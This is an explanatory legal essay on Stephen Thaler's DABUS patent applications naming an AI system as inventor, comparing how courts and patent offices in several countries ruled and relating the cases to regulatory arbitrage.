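# Rulings on AI inventors and what they show about regulatory arbitrage in AI

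## Patents, inventors and the DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, built a system he calls DABUS. From October 2018 he applied for patents on two inventions, a drinks container and a flashing beacon, naming DABUS as the inventor. According to his legal team, no applicant had openly named an AI system before. Patent offices and courts around the world then had to decide whether an AI system can legally be an inventor, and they did not all agree. An applicant who fails in one country and succeeds in another seems similar to a company that moves to wherever the rules are loosest, though how similar depends on some details of how patents work.

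### What a patent gives, and where

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which can be a product or a way of doing something. For a limited period, generally 20 years from the filing date, nobody else may commercially make, use, import or sell the invention without the owner's consent. In return, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes that description. This summary follows the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the main patent treaties.

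Each country grants its own patents, which have force only on its territory, a principle that WIPO's *Patent law* traces to national sovereignty. Suppose a firm holds a patent on a bottle in Japan and nowhere else. It can stop a rival from making the bottle in Japan or importing it there, but it can't stop a factory in Brazil from making the same bottle for Brazilian shops. Some groups of countries share a regional office, such as the European Patent Office (EPO), whose patents can take effect in several member states but have no force outside the region.

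The Paris Convention, a treaty that still governs much of this field, keeps national patent systems independent. WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* explains that a grant in one member state does not oblige any other state to grant, and that no state may refuse or annul a patent on the ground that another state has done so. An applicant who loses in several countries can therefore still get a fresh decision in another.

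### Inventor, applicant and owner

A patent application involves three roles, often filled by different parties: the inventor, who made the invention; the applicant, who asks for the patent; and the owner, who holds the patent once the patent office grants it. If an engineer at a drinks company devises a new bottle as part of the job, the engineer is the inventor, while the company applies for the patent and owns it. The company may later sell the patent to someone who played no part in designing the bottle.

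In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court went through the relevant provisions of the Patents Act 1977. Any person may apply for a patent, but it may go only to the inventor, to someone with a better claim to the invention when it was made (usually an employer), or to a person who has taken over the rights of either. So an owner who is not the inventor needs a chain of title that leads back to one. The inventor also has a right to be named in the patent, which the Paris Convention guarantees as well.

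Thaler named DABUS as inventor and himself as applicant, and any patent would belong to him, not the machine. To explain why he would own what DABUS invented, his team relied on accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf.

### From first filing to revocation

An applicant first files at a national or regional office, and the date of that filing becomes the priority date. Under the Paris Convention, the applicant then has 12 months to file for the same invention in other member states, and those later applications are treated as if they were filed on the priority date. An invention must be new to be patented, but if the applicant shows it at a trade fair two months after the first filing, the display does not spoil an application in another country six months later. Under the treaty text published by WIPO, the first filing keeps this effect "whatever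 may be the subsequent fate of the application", so the applicant can still rely on the priority date elsewhere if the first office refuses the application.

Thaler filed applications in Britain and at the EPO on 17 October 2018 (the container) and 7 November 2018 (the beacon). The Indian Patent Office (2026) lists the EPO filings as the source of his priority dates.

Within the 12 months, an applicant can file country by country or file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which has 159 member states. WIPO's *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* describes the procedure for applicants. A single application, in one language and with one set of fees, has the legal effect of a national application in every member state. One of the larger patent offices searches for earlier publications that might defeat the claim and writes a non-binding opinion on whether the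 invention looks patentable. WIPO publishes the application shortly after 18 months from the priority date. Nobody grants a patent at this stage. The applicant mainly gains time, usually until 30 months from the priority date, to decide which countries are worth the local fees, translations and attorneys.

The national phase follows, in which the applicant takes the case to each chosen office separately. Thaler combined his two inventions in one international application on 17 September 2019, a month before his first 12-month period ran out. The usual date for entering the national phase was April 2021, 30 months after October 2018, but he did not wait that long everywhere. His Indian application dates from 5 May 2020.

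Each office then applies its own law. The question of who the inventor is normally comes up in the formalities examination, when the office checks that the forms are complete and valid. On his British forms, for example, Thaler stated that he was not an inventor and named no other person. In November 2018 the UK Intellectual Property Office asked him to identify the inventor and indicate how he had acquired the right to a patent, and gave him 16 months from filing to do so. On 23 July 2019 he answered that DABUS had created both inventions and that he owned DABUS.

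The British check on inventorship is deliberately light because the patent office lacks the resources to investigate every claim. Applicants need only name the person they believe to be the inventor and indicate, without proving it, how they acquired the right to the patent. But if they do not give an adequate answer, the law treats the application as withdrawn.

A substantive examination covers whether an invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, and whether it has an industrial use. In a report from October 2021, the Indian examiner compared Thaler's container with three earlier documents on containers, one German, one Japanese and one American, and asked whether a skilled designer could have reached his version from them by routine steps. The examiner objected separately to the naming of DABUS as inventor. An application can pass either the formal or the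 substantive examination and fail the other. Not every office carries out both, and South Africa's examines only formalities.

If the office is satisfied, it grants the patent. The owner must then pay renewal fees and find and sue infringers. A competitor can ask a court to revoke the patent, for instance because the invention was not new, and many offices also hear such challenges. If the office did no substantive examination, a lawsuit may be the first test of whether the invention deserved a patent.

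### DABUS and its two inventions

DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", although the US appeals court's opinion, as quoted by the Fed Circuit Blog (2022), gives the last word as "Science". Thaler has described it as a collection of source code and a software program. *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence* (Butler, 2019) describes two systems of neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units). The first, made up of many networks, generates new ideas by altering its own interconnections. The second detects the important consequences of those ideas and reinforces the ones it predicts to be novel and salient.

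The first invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose shape repeats similar detail at different scales. The wall is nearly uniform in thickness, so each pit on the outside forms a bulge on the inside, and vice versa. Two such containers can lock together by fitting the bulges of one into the pits of the other, which would remove the need for the plastic rings that hold a six-pack. The application also claims better grip and heat transfer.

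The second is a light beacon, which the application calls a "neural flame", for attracting attention in an emergency. It flashes about four times per second, in a pattern with a fractal dimension of about one half. For a series of pulses, this number measures how fully they fill the time line, from zero for a handful of isolated instants to one for an unbroken signal. A value of one half implies clusters of flashes with gaps of many different lengths. The pattern is meant to trigger the filters that people or machines use to pick out anomalies, and so to stand out from competing lights.

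### The doubt about the machine's part

Thaler maintains that he contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. Conception is the American term for forming the definite idea of the complete invention. Thaler has also said that any skilled person could have put DABUS's output into practice. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page, written by the team behind the applications, states that DABUS would therefore have been the sole inventor if it had been human, at least under American and British law.

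Some patent attorneys do not believe that DABUS devised the inventions, or at least see no reason to. In March 2021 a technology committee of epi, the institute of European patent attorneys, commented that the machine's contribution "appears spurious", because the patent specification does not explain how DABUS devised the inventions and Thaler's side had not explained it during the proceedings either. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, notes that the fractal pulses in the beacon application simply arrive as an "input signal", with no mention of an AI system generating them, so it is hard to see what DABUS contributed. FICPI finds the same problem with the container.

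In fairness to Thaler, a patent specification has to explain how to make the invention, but applicants do not normally have to explain how they thought of it. The project also refers readers to a 2021 article by Thaler, *Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI*, for detail on how DABUS works and invents. But a general description of the system would not answer epi, because it leaves out what Thaler fed in to get these two outputs, what came out, and how much work a person did to turn that into a patent claim. It seems reasonable to ask for that history when the whole case rests on no human having invented anything.

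The British and American proceedings did not establish whether DABUS created the inventions. The UK Intellectual Property Office took Thaler's factual assertions as given, and the UK Supreme Court noted that nobody had investigated whether they were true. The American patent office did not challenge his account either, as McFarlane and Gan (2024) report, and the appeals court treated it as undisputed. The rulings in both countries therefore address how patent law would treat an invention if a machine had made it with no human inventor, and they are not evidence that DABUS invented anything.

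### The Artificial Inventor Project

The applications are part of the Artificial Inventor Project, a campaign led by Ryan Abbott, a physician, patent attorney and professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey. Thaler, who founded and runs the company Imagination Engines, supplied the AI system and its output. The legal theory came from Abbott, whose article *I Think, Therefore I Invent* appeared in 2016, two years before the first filing. The project's *Team* page lists attorneys from countries including Brazil and Saudi Arabia, all of whom work without a fee.

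In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) described the project as a series of test cases seeking intellectual property rights for AI output that has no traditional human inventor or author. Its stated aims are to promote debate about the social, economic and legal effects of AI and to obtain guidance on what the law will protect. Abbott also asked Congress to amend the law so that such inventions are patentable, with the AI system listed as inventor and its owner holding the patent.

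The team argues for patentability mostly on the basis of incentives. If owners of inventive machines can get patents, they will build more such machines, publish results they would otherwise keep secret, and pay for the costly work of bringing products to market, which in medicine means clinical trials. The argument for naming the machine as inventor is that a person who dishonestly takes credit for its work devalues the credit that human inventors earn. In the United States and Canada, a false statement about inventorship can also bring criminal penalties.

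As of March 2026, the project counts filings in 18 jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EPO. The Korean patent office counted 16 countries in October 2022, according to Jeong's *"Still Premature" KIPO Declares AI Inventions and Patent Applications 'Invalid'*. The difference may be due to later filings or to the method of counting, since the EPO is not a country. The project simplifies when it describes all 18 as stemming from the single international application of September 2019, because the first British and European filings came almost a year earlier and Thaler filed two American applications in July 2019.

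Many patent offices judged the same two inventions under different laws, which raises the question of whether Thaler's team was looking for a lenient jurisdiction. The larger question is whether AI developers can escape safety rules by choosing where they operate, and whether the inventorship rulings help answer it.

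## What counts as regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage is at issue both in asking whether Thaler's team was looking for a lenient patent office and in asking whether an AI developer can escape safety rules by moving. Lawyers use the term loosely. According to *White shoes in gray areas* (Murray, 2025), it became common in the 1980s, when writers on financial regulation applied it to clever strategies for avoiding or lightening regulatory burdens. Murray's later article, *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (2026), finds "scant agreement" on what the term covers. Some people now use it for every kind of legal avoidance, which Murray thinks encourages the view that all regulation is futile.

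### Four definitions

In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) restates his 1997 definition of regulatory arbitrage as financial transactions "designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profit opportunities" that differing regulations or laws create. Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, describes parties exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. They restructure the deal to save regulatory costs without changing its economics too much.

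Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, says regulatory arbitrage requires two products that do the same job for the buyer and a fairly stable legal difference that makes one of them cheaper, by more than the arbitrage itself costs. Her example is a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments. An investor doesn't care whether a bank books the swap in New York or Dubai. If Dubai's rules make it cheaper and are likely to keep doing so, it may be worth paying an adviser with an office there.

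*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives the widest definition, which covers structuring any activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in the law. Pollman suggests that the exact wording matters less than the general idea of strategic avoidance.

In all four definitions, someone changes the legal form of an activity and keeps most of its substance. The definitions differ in what else they include. Partnoy's 1997 wording covers only financial transactions designed for the purpose, so a bank that moved for cheap office space and happened to come under a milder law would not count. Riles includes both "jurisdictional" arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries, and "categorical" arbitrage, which exploits different legal categories and can take place within one country. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives a categorical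 example from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but were not legally "genetically modified".

Pollman also reports a category proposed by the legal scholar Kristelia García, in which a party uses a rule for a purpose legislators did not intend. For instance, a business might send a baseless copyright complaint to get a bad review taken down. Riles's definition seems to exclude this, because the business isn't swapping one legal treatment for another.

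It is also unclear how closely the economics of the two arrangements must match. Pollman retells Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although its owners would have better control over its managers under Delaware law. The business is the same in either place, but the owners give up some control, so the arrangements are not exactly equivalent.

Fleischer calls regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal" planning technique. Partnoy objects that this assumes away the interesting question of whether the parties themselves believe their transaction is legal. Enforcement is inconsistent, so a firm may expect to profit even from a transaction of doubtful legality.

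Scholars also disagree about whether arbitrage is bad by definition. García calls it distortionary at its core. Cauble's *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (2017) considers instruments that count as debt for tax purposes and as equity under financial regulators' capital rules, and concludes that such an inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself.

Regulatory arbitrage can be defined, without implying blame, as arranging an activity so that a more lenient rule applies while the activity's economic substance stays much the same.

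### Where arbitrage ends

Forum shopping means choosing a court or authority because it is likely to decide in your favour. Governments do it too. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, recount how developed countries moved talks on intellectual property in trade from a United Nations trade body to WIPO and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. No firm had to rearrange its business for that, so it was not arbitrage. A harder case is a company close to insolvency that moves its head office abroad because the courts there are kinder to managers and apply their own insolvency law. The company has chosen the rule along with the court, so the move is both forum shopping and arbitrage. Ringe (2016), in *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets*, uses both terms for moves of this kind. Patent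 filings can also be both, since each patent office applies its own law.

Someone who brings a test case mainly wants a ruling on a legal question or a change in the law, as Thaler's team says of its own filings, whereas someone engaged in arbitrage needs the law to stay as it is, at least until the savings have paid for the arrangement. Pollman finds both attitudes in the ride-hailing company Uber. It classed its drivers as independent contractors, which was at least a credible reading of employment law, but it set out to change the taxi laws, which in most places were hostile to its whole business. If such a company asked a court to confirm that its drivers are contractors, a win would save it money and also settle the law for its competitors. Asking whether the company would accept a quiet deal with the regulator helps classify the lawsuit. A firm that only wants the savings would take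 the deal, while a test-case litigant needs a public judgment and may find even a defeat useful if it prompts legislation.

Evasion means breaking a rule that applies and trying not to get caught. One tool for evasion was Uber's Greyball software, which identified officials posing as passengers and showed them a fake version of the app. But the line between avoiding a rule and evading it can be hard to draw. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. One of their examples concerns the EU AI Act, which includes some degree of autonomy in its definition of an AI system. A firm could have an employee nominally approve every output and then argue that the Act doesn't apply because the system has no autonomy. If a court accepts that argument, the firm has engaged in arbitrage, but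 if the court rejects it, the same conduct may have been illegal from the start.

A firm that stops selling in a strict country also escapes that country's rules, but this is not arbitrage, because giving up the business there changes the substance of the firm's activity. The file-sharing service Kazaa's move was arbitrage, because it changed its legal home without leaving its markets. After litigation in the Netherlands, its founders sold the software to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. Pollman describes this as "jurisdictional exit", but people in countries with copyright law could still download and use the program.

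Governments engage in regulatory competition when they change their rules to attract or keep firms. This often follows arbitrage but can happen without it. The bank HSBC repeatedly threatened to move its headquarters out of London but, when Ringe was writing, had never done so. In 2015 the British government nevertheless planned to halve its levy on banks' balance sheets and apply it only to their local operations. According to *The Economist*, which Ringe quotes, an unspoken aim was to keep HSBC and another bank, Standard Chartered, from moving to Asia. If that is right, the government was competing for firms that had not moved. Regulatory competition that lowers standards is called a race to the bottom. Some scholars expect a race to the top instead, in which the most efficient rules win.

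### Four conditions

Laws differ in many ways between jurisdictions, and firms don't exploit most of these differences. A firm gains by moving to a more lenient jurisdiction only if four conditions hold.

1. The rules differ, clearly enough for the firm to compare them and for long enough to repay the effort.
2. The firm can change the connecting factor, which is the fact that decides whose law applies. It might be the place where a company is registered, where it does its work or where it sells.
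3. The benefit of the lenient rule survives in the markets the firm cares about.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

American corporate law makes the second condition easy to meet. A company can register in any state, wherever its headquarters are, and that state's law governs its internal affairs. Some European countries have instead used the "real seat" doctrine, which applies the law of the place where a company has its headquarters, so registering elsewhere does not change which law applies.

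Financial firms can often take the third condition for granted, because a swap is worth the same to the investor wherever the bank books it, but other firms can't. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters would handle the data of 1.5 billion users instead of its Irish office. Pollman notes that American privacy law was less strict. But the regulation also protects people in the EU when they use services from companies based elsewhere, so the change could help Facebook only with users outside the EU.

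### When moving pays

Fleischer states the fourth condition in words: this kind of planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings outweigh the increase in transaction costs. Combined with the third condition, it becomes an inequality:

s × G > M + L

All the amounts of money must cover the same period, such as a year.

- G is the gain the firm would make if the lenient rule applied to its business everywhere.
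- s is the share of that gain that survives, from 0 to 1. It depends on the value of each market, so one strict country can bring s down to 0.3 if 70% of the potential gain lies there.
- M is the cost of moving. It includes lawyers, premises and lost staff, as well as anything that is worse about the new location's other laws.
- L is the value the firm loses in strict markets because it moved, for example if customers leave or a regulator withdraws a licence. The cost of continuing to follow the strict rule there does not belong in L, because s already accounts for it.

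Suppose a toy manufacturer would save $10 million a year if looser testing rules applied to everything it sells. Moving the factory would cost the equivalent of $2 million a year, and some retailers in strict countries would drop the brand, costing it another $1 million. If every country accepts toys tested under the rules of the place where they were made, s is 1. The manufacturer would save $10 million at a cost of $3 million, so it moves.

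Now suppose the strict countries, which account for 80% of the potential saving, require their own tests for every toy sold there, wherever it was made. Then s falls to 0.2, and only $2 million of the gain remains. That is less than the $3 million cost, so the manufacturer stays where it is, even though the lenient country has not changed its law. With these costs, the manufacturer moves only if s is above 0.3, which is (M + L) / G.

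How hard it is to move varies a lot between businesses. Profits on paper are easy to move. Apple put billions in profits into subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish tax law, and when Ireland cracked down, it moved the arrangement to Jersey in the Channel Islands. But technology companies keep their headquarters in expensive places such as San Francisco and New York, which Pollman attributes partly to the skilled workers and investors there. Pollman also points out that a company that chooses a location for one law becomes subject to others. Facebook used its Irish office for the low corporate tax rate, but being in Ireland also subjected it to European privacy law.

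L can be large when a firm needs permission to operate. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, citing the Greyball software and failures that affected public safety. A court restored the licence in 2018, for a shorter term than usual, after Uber agreed to changes, including an independent board for its British operations. Since Greyball was a tool for evasion, the episode is weak evidence that lawful arbitrage would provoke the same reaction.

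A firm also has to guess how s will change after it moves. American banks stopped guaranteeing some of their foreign subsidiaries' swaps, which took those deals outside new American trading rules. Ringe reports that the American regulator then began working to close the gap.

Partnoy argues that a gap caused by regulation, unlike an ordinary price gap, doesn't usually close through trading. If oil is cheap in one port and expensive in another, traders buy in the first and sell in the second until the prices meet. But suppose a bank owns a share worth $100, and capital rules add a cost of 1%, for a total of $101. A derivative (here, a contract that gives the bank the same economic position) adds only 0.5%, for a total of $100.50. The 50-cent difference lasts until someone changes the rules, no matter how many banks switch to the derivative.

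### Arguments for and against arbitrage

One argument for regulatory arbitrage is that it exposes bad rules. A rational firm spends money on avoiding a rule only if complying would cost it more, so legislators can infer from the avoidance that the rule is expensive. Partnoy's example is the exchange-traded fund, a type of investment fund that grew partly in response to costly rules for ordinary mutual funds. This information is useful, but legislators also need to know the rule's benefits, which they can't infer from avoidance. For example, a factory's efforts to avoid a ban on dumping waste in a river show that the ban is expensive for the factory, but not what clean water is worth to people downstream.

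Arbitrage can also support experiment. Ringe argues that if governments try different rules and firms can choose among them, competition becomes a way to discover which rules work. Cihon and colleagues report a similar argument that, in international governance, many separate bodies can try different policies and learn from one another. They are unsure whether this will work for AI, partly because a few powerful states can pick the forum that suits them.

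Countries with different rules are also less likely to fail together. Riles notes that Canada and Japan had not fully adopted the prevailing North Atlantic approach to financial regulation and fared better in the 2008 crisis than countries that had. This supports letting countries keep different rules, but arbitrage can undermine those differences by letting firms escape the stricter ones. An experiment with a lenient rule is also misleading if the harm falls abroad, because the government that made the rule sees the new business and little of the damage.

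The American insurer AIG is the standard cautionary example of this kind of harm, known as a spillover. Traders at a subsidiary's London office, largely outside the authority of American insurance and finance regulators, made trades that nearly caused the parent company to collapse in 2008. According to Riles, this left American taxpayers liable for $182 billion.

Another objection to regulatory arbitrage is that it is unfair. Fleischer concludes that rich, well-advised and politically connected people do avoid burdens that everyone else has to bear, as intuition suggests. Riles adds that arbitrage can be undemocratic, because a law may express what a political community values, and a tax haven can cancel that choice without persuading any voters. But she thinks arbitrage can do good when it gets around differences that exist only because of history, such as those between some countries'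 accounting conventions.

Much of the disagreement is about who is harmed and whether they had a say. Ringe sees a weaker case for government intervention the less a move harms third parties. Shareholders can vote on a move to another state's corporate law, and creditors can negotiate protections before a company changes its insolvency regime. People in another country who are injured by a dangerous product usually have no such opportunity, so arbitrage around a safety rule is much harder to defend.

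## Can a machine be named as inventor? The rulings compared

Thaler had to argue his case under statutes with different wording, but the underlying argument stayed the same. It has four premises.

1. The container and the beacon pass the ordinary tests for a patent: they are new, inventive and useful.
2. The word "inventor" in patent law can include a machine.
3. Whoever owns a machine owns what it makes, inventions included (accession).
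4. The purpose of patent law, which is to encourage inventions and their disclosure, favours a grant.

To get a patent that names DABUS as inventor, Thaler must show that the invention is patentable, that a machine can be an inventor, and that he owns the invention by accession. His appeal to the purpose of patent law is not enough on its own, but he used it to argue that courts should read ambiguous wording generously, both on who can invent and on who owns the result. An application fails if any one of the three premises fails, so most courts rejected one or two and did not decide the others, which does not mean they accepted them.

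### Whether the inventions deserved a patent

Most of the rulings never reached this question. The best evidence in Thaler's favour comes from Britain. The Artificial Inventor Project says it filed there first because the UK office can give a preliminary view on novelty, obviousness and usefulness before it deals with the inventor's name. The project reports that both applications passed.

The Indian Patent Office took the opposite view of the container, finding it obvious in light of earlier designs and common general knowledge, according to IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). This was one of two grounds on which the office refused the application on 15 April 2026. Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026) stresses that it is independent of the dispute about DABUS. Even if Thaler persuades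 an Indian court that a machine can be an inventor, he must also overturn the finding of obviousness to get a patent there.

In Japan, Thaler argued that the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, requires members to offer patents for inventions whether or not a human made them. The treaty obliges members to offer patents for inventions that are new, inventive and capable of industrial application. The Intellectual Property High Court (2025), which hears Japan's patent appeals, replied that the treaty does not define "invention". The court added that AI systems had not been able to invent autonomously until recently, so it could not read the treaty as requiring members to protect what they make.

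### Whether "inventor" can mean a machine

Only one judge has accepted that a machine can be an inventor. On 30 July 2021, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia overturned the Australian patent office's refusal ([2021] FCA 879). Australia's Patents Act 1990 does not define "inventor". Beach treated it as an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever performs an action, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", so an inventor could be a thing that invents. He found nothing in the Act to rule this out.

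Five judges of the same court, sitting as a Full Court, reversed him on 13 April 2022 ([2022] FCAFC 62). HGM Legal's *Can AI be an inventor?* reports that the decision was unanimous. The judges focused less on the meaning of the word "inventor" than on its role in the Act. As in Britain, every route to a patent starts with the inventor, who must therefore be able to hold a legal right and pass it on. This seems to me the better argument, since dictionaries show only that a word like "inventor" can cover machines, as "dishwasher" does, but patent rights depend on who the inventor is.

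The Australian case was also odd because both sides accepted that DABUS, not Thaler, was the inventor, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Court overturns finding that AI systems can be an “inventor”*. The Full Court pointed out that nobody had explored whether a human might qualify as the inventor. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, which Mallesons' *All systems down* calls "the end of the road" for the challenge.

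American law gave Thaler less room, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, decided on 5 August 2022, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an individual is a human being. It noted that the Act refers to the individual as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Rules Inventorship Must Be Natural Human Beings* describes the ruling as resting on the plain text. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2023. In March 2026 it also declined to hear Thaler's parallel case, in which he sought to register a copyright with an AI system as author (Holland & Knight, 2026).

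The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. On 20 December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this means a natural person. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes the court's remark that "DABUS is not a person at all". The court expressly left open whether the law should allow patents on advances that machines make autonomously.

The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal had reached the same result on 21 December 2021, in decision J 8/20 on the container and a companion decision on the beacon. The official summary of the companion decision, *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021), reads in full: "A machine is not an inventor within the meaning of the EPC" (the European Patent Convention, the treaty the office applies). The board reasoned that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity, meaning someone who can hold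 rights, and it refused to refer the question to the office's highest panel.

The Japanese judgment best shows how a court can reach this answer without a definition. On the form that asks for the inventor's name, Thaler had written "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention". The court found two ways in the Patent Act for a right to a patent to arise. Normally the right belongs to the person who made the invention, but if an employee made it on the job, the right can belong to the employer from the start. Both presuppose a human inventor, because the provision on employees lists companies and governments among possible employers but not among possible employees.

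The court found a further clue in the wording of the forms. In Japanese, a person's full name is a *shimei* and an organisation's name is a *meishō*. The Act lets applicants and patent owners give either, but requires the inventor's *shimei*. The court conceded that the Act's definition of "invention" does not mention who made it, so the term might cover inventions made by a machine. However, the Act contains no procedure for granting patents on them.

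Thaler replied that legislators wrote these statutes before anyone expected a machine to invent, so their silence should not count against him. The Seoul High Court (2024) held that adding AI systems to a law that plainly refers to humans would go beyond legitimate interpretation. In New Zealand, Thaler had to argue differently, because parliament passed the Patents Act in 2013, when AI was already well known. His lawyer, Clive Elliott, said in RNZ's *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?* that parliament knew about AI and did not exclude it. New Zealand's High Court had inferred the opposite, that legislators who wanted to allow non-human inventors would have provided for them explicitly.

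Neither inference from silence is very strong. Thaler argued that machines are included whether or not the legislators had thought of them, so what the legislators knew doesn't really support his position. Parliament might also not have considered the matter at all, which weakens the High Court's inference.

Canada's Commissioner of Patents made a similar argument. Law360 Canada's *Canadian Intellectual Property Office rules AI cannot be inventor* quotes the commissioner's view that machine inventorship would be "a radical departure" from the intended meaning of the law. According to Bennett Jones' *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*, Thaler objects that this fixes the meaning of "inventor" in the past, and that courts should let it develop with technology. Courts do sometimes read old words to cover new things, but here a court would also have to invent rules on who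 gets the machine's rights.

Thaler also tried to stop national offices from examining whether an inventor must be human. In May 2021, the Korean office asked him to name a human inventor, and he responded by correcting the Korean spelling of "DABUS". He did not name one after a second request in February 2022, and the office invalidated the application that September. Before the Seoul Administrative Court (2023), he argued that the Patent Cooperation Treaty, under which he had filed his international application, allows a national office to check only whether the national and international forms name the same inventor and whether that statement of inventorship is true. Both forms named DABUS, but the court upheld the invalidation. India's patent office similarly held that a declaration under the treaty naming a non-human inventor does not replace what Indian law requires.

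### Whether the owner of the machine owns the invention

DABUS, unlike a human employee, never had title to the invention, so it had none to pass on to Thaler. He therefore needed the doctrine of accession, which would give him the invention directly, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf.

Justice Beach accepted that Thaler had a claim to the patent because he owned and controlled DABUS and possessed its output. He considered Thaler's claim the clearest of anyone's, at least on those facts. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It held that accession gives the owner of a tangible thing the new tangible things it produces, but does not extend to inventions, which are intangible. A calf can be in only one field at a time, whereas any number of people can have the same idea. Similarly, owning a camera does not give someone the copyright in photographs a friend takes with it.

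The project compares DABUS's inventions to bitcoin from a mining computer and the goodwill of a business. These examples fit the British distinction badly, because both are intangible and still belong to the owner. I don't think they make the argument succeed, though. A patent exists only if a statute creates it, so owning the machine entitles someone to a patent only if the statute provides for that.

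In Japan, Thaler relied on articles of the Civil Code that give an owner or possessor the "fruits" of a thing. The court held that an AI system is not a tangible object, so nobody can own it in the Code's sense, and that a right to a patent is neither a product of a thing nor payment for its use. More fundamentally, it said, patent law has to define any property right in an invention, and Japan's does not give one to the owner of an AI system. The Seoul High Court found no basis in Korean law for such a right either, and the Indian and Canadian offices also rejected the argument. Thaler has renewed it in his Canadian appeal, according to Mondaq's *DABUS down, not done*.

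Accession, the claim to own an invention through owning the machine that made it, was an obstacle even where a court was less strict about naming an inventor. The European board thought the duty to designate an inventor might serve no purpose if there was no human to designate. It still required Thaler to state how he had acquired the right to the patent, and the convention does not recognise owning a machine as a way to acquire it. Israel may be another example. The project describes it as a jurisdiction where applications do not have to disclose an inventor, yet Thaler's application failed there too.

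### Lord Justice Birss's dissent

All three judges agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor when the English Court of Appeal split two to one in September 2021, though people sometimes cite the split as evidence of judicial disagreement about machine inventors. ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules* reports Lord Justice Birss's dissent alongside the majority, and a judge in a later British case, *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, noted that Birss agreed on this point.

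Birss disagreed, because he thought the patent office should have accepted Thaler's honest answers about the inventor and his own right to the patent, which the office does not investigate, and let the applications continue. A patent granted this way would not have named an inventor, and a third party with a better claim could have challenged Thaler's title later.

Birss's view has some appeal because it doesn't penalise an applicant for candour. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless sided with the majority. Thaler had identified no person as inventor, and the office could see without investigating any facts that owning DABUS gave him no legal right to a patent. If Birss's view had prevailed, Thaler could have obtained a British patent without any court accepting a machine as inventor.

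### Whether the purpose of patent law favours a grant

Beach gave this premise weight. The stated object of the Australian Act is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation, and he thought recognising machine inventors would serve it. The Full Court warned against interpreting a statute according to what judges consider desirable policy. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and without a basis in the text. The Seoul High Court left the question of protection to legislation, after public discussion.

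The Japanese court went further into policy. It observed that a patent is not a "heaven-sent natural right" but a tool of industrial policy, and that nobody had yet worked out whether it suits inventions by machines. It cited a 2016 report by a government committee, which feared that AI systems could produce far more material than humans can. If the law treated that output like human work, the committee warned, the systems' owners might monopolise a vast amount of knowledge, and people might find that a machine had already created whatever they thought of. The court also questioned whether machine inventions should get the same 20-year exclusive right as human ones. It concluded only that simply including them in the present system would not necessarily encourage invention.

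HGM Legal raise the opposite worry, that drug companies may avoid using AI if they can't get patents on what it finds. But drug projects normally involve chemists and biologists, and a bar on machine inventors prevents a patent only if none of them did enough to count as an inventor. How many patents companies would lose therefore depends on how much a human must contribute, which the DABUS cases about naming a machine did not settle.

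Thaler's most awkward argument for the courts is that requiring a human name will tempt people to put their own names on inventions their machines made. He argued in Japan that nobody could then bring proceedings to invalidate such a patent on the ground that it had been taken from the true inventor, because the true inventor would be a machine. The court accepted that this was a problem with the existing law. It noted that an examiner could still refuse the application and that a competitor accused of infringement could raise the false claim as a defence, though both depend on somebody finding out what the machine did.

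### The South African patent

In July 2021, South Africa granted a patent that lists DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner. Mondaq's *AI inventor coming to Canada* dates the grant two days before Beach's ruling. The country's patent office examines only formalities, but the project stresses that the inventor's name is one of them.

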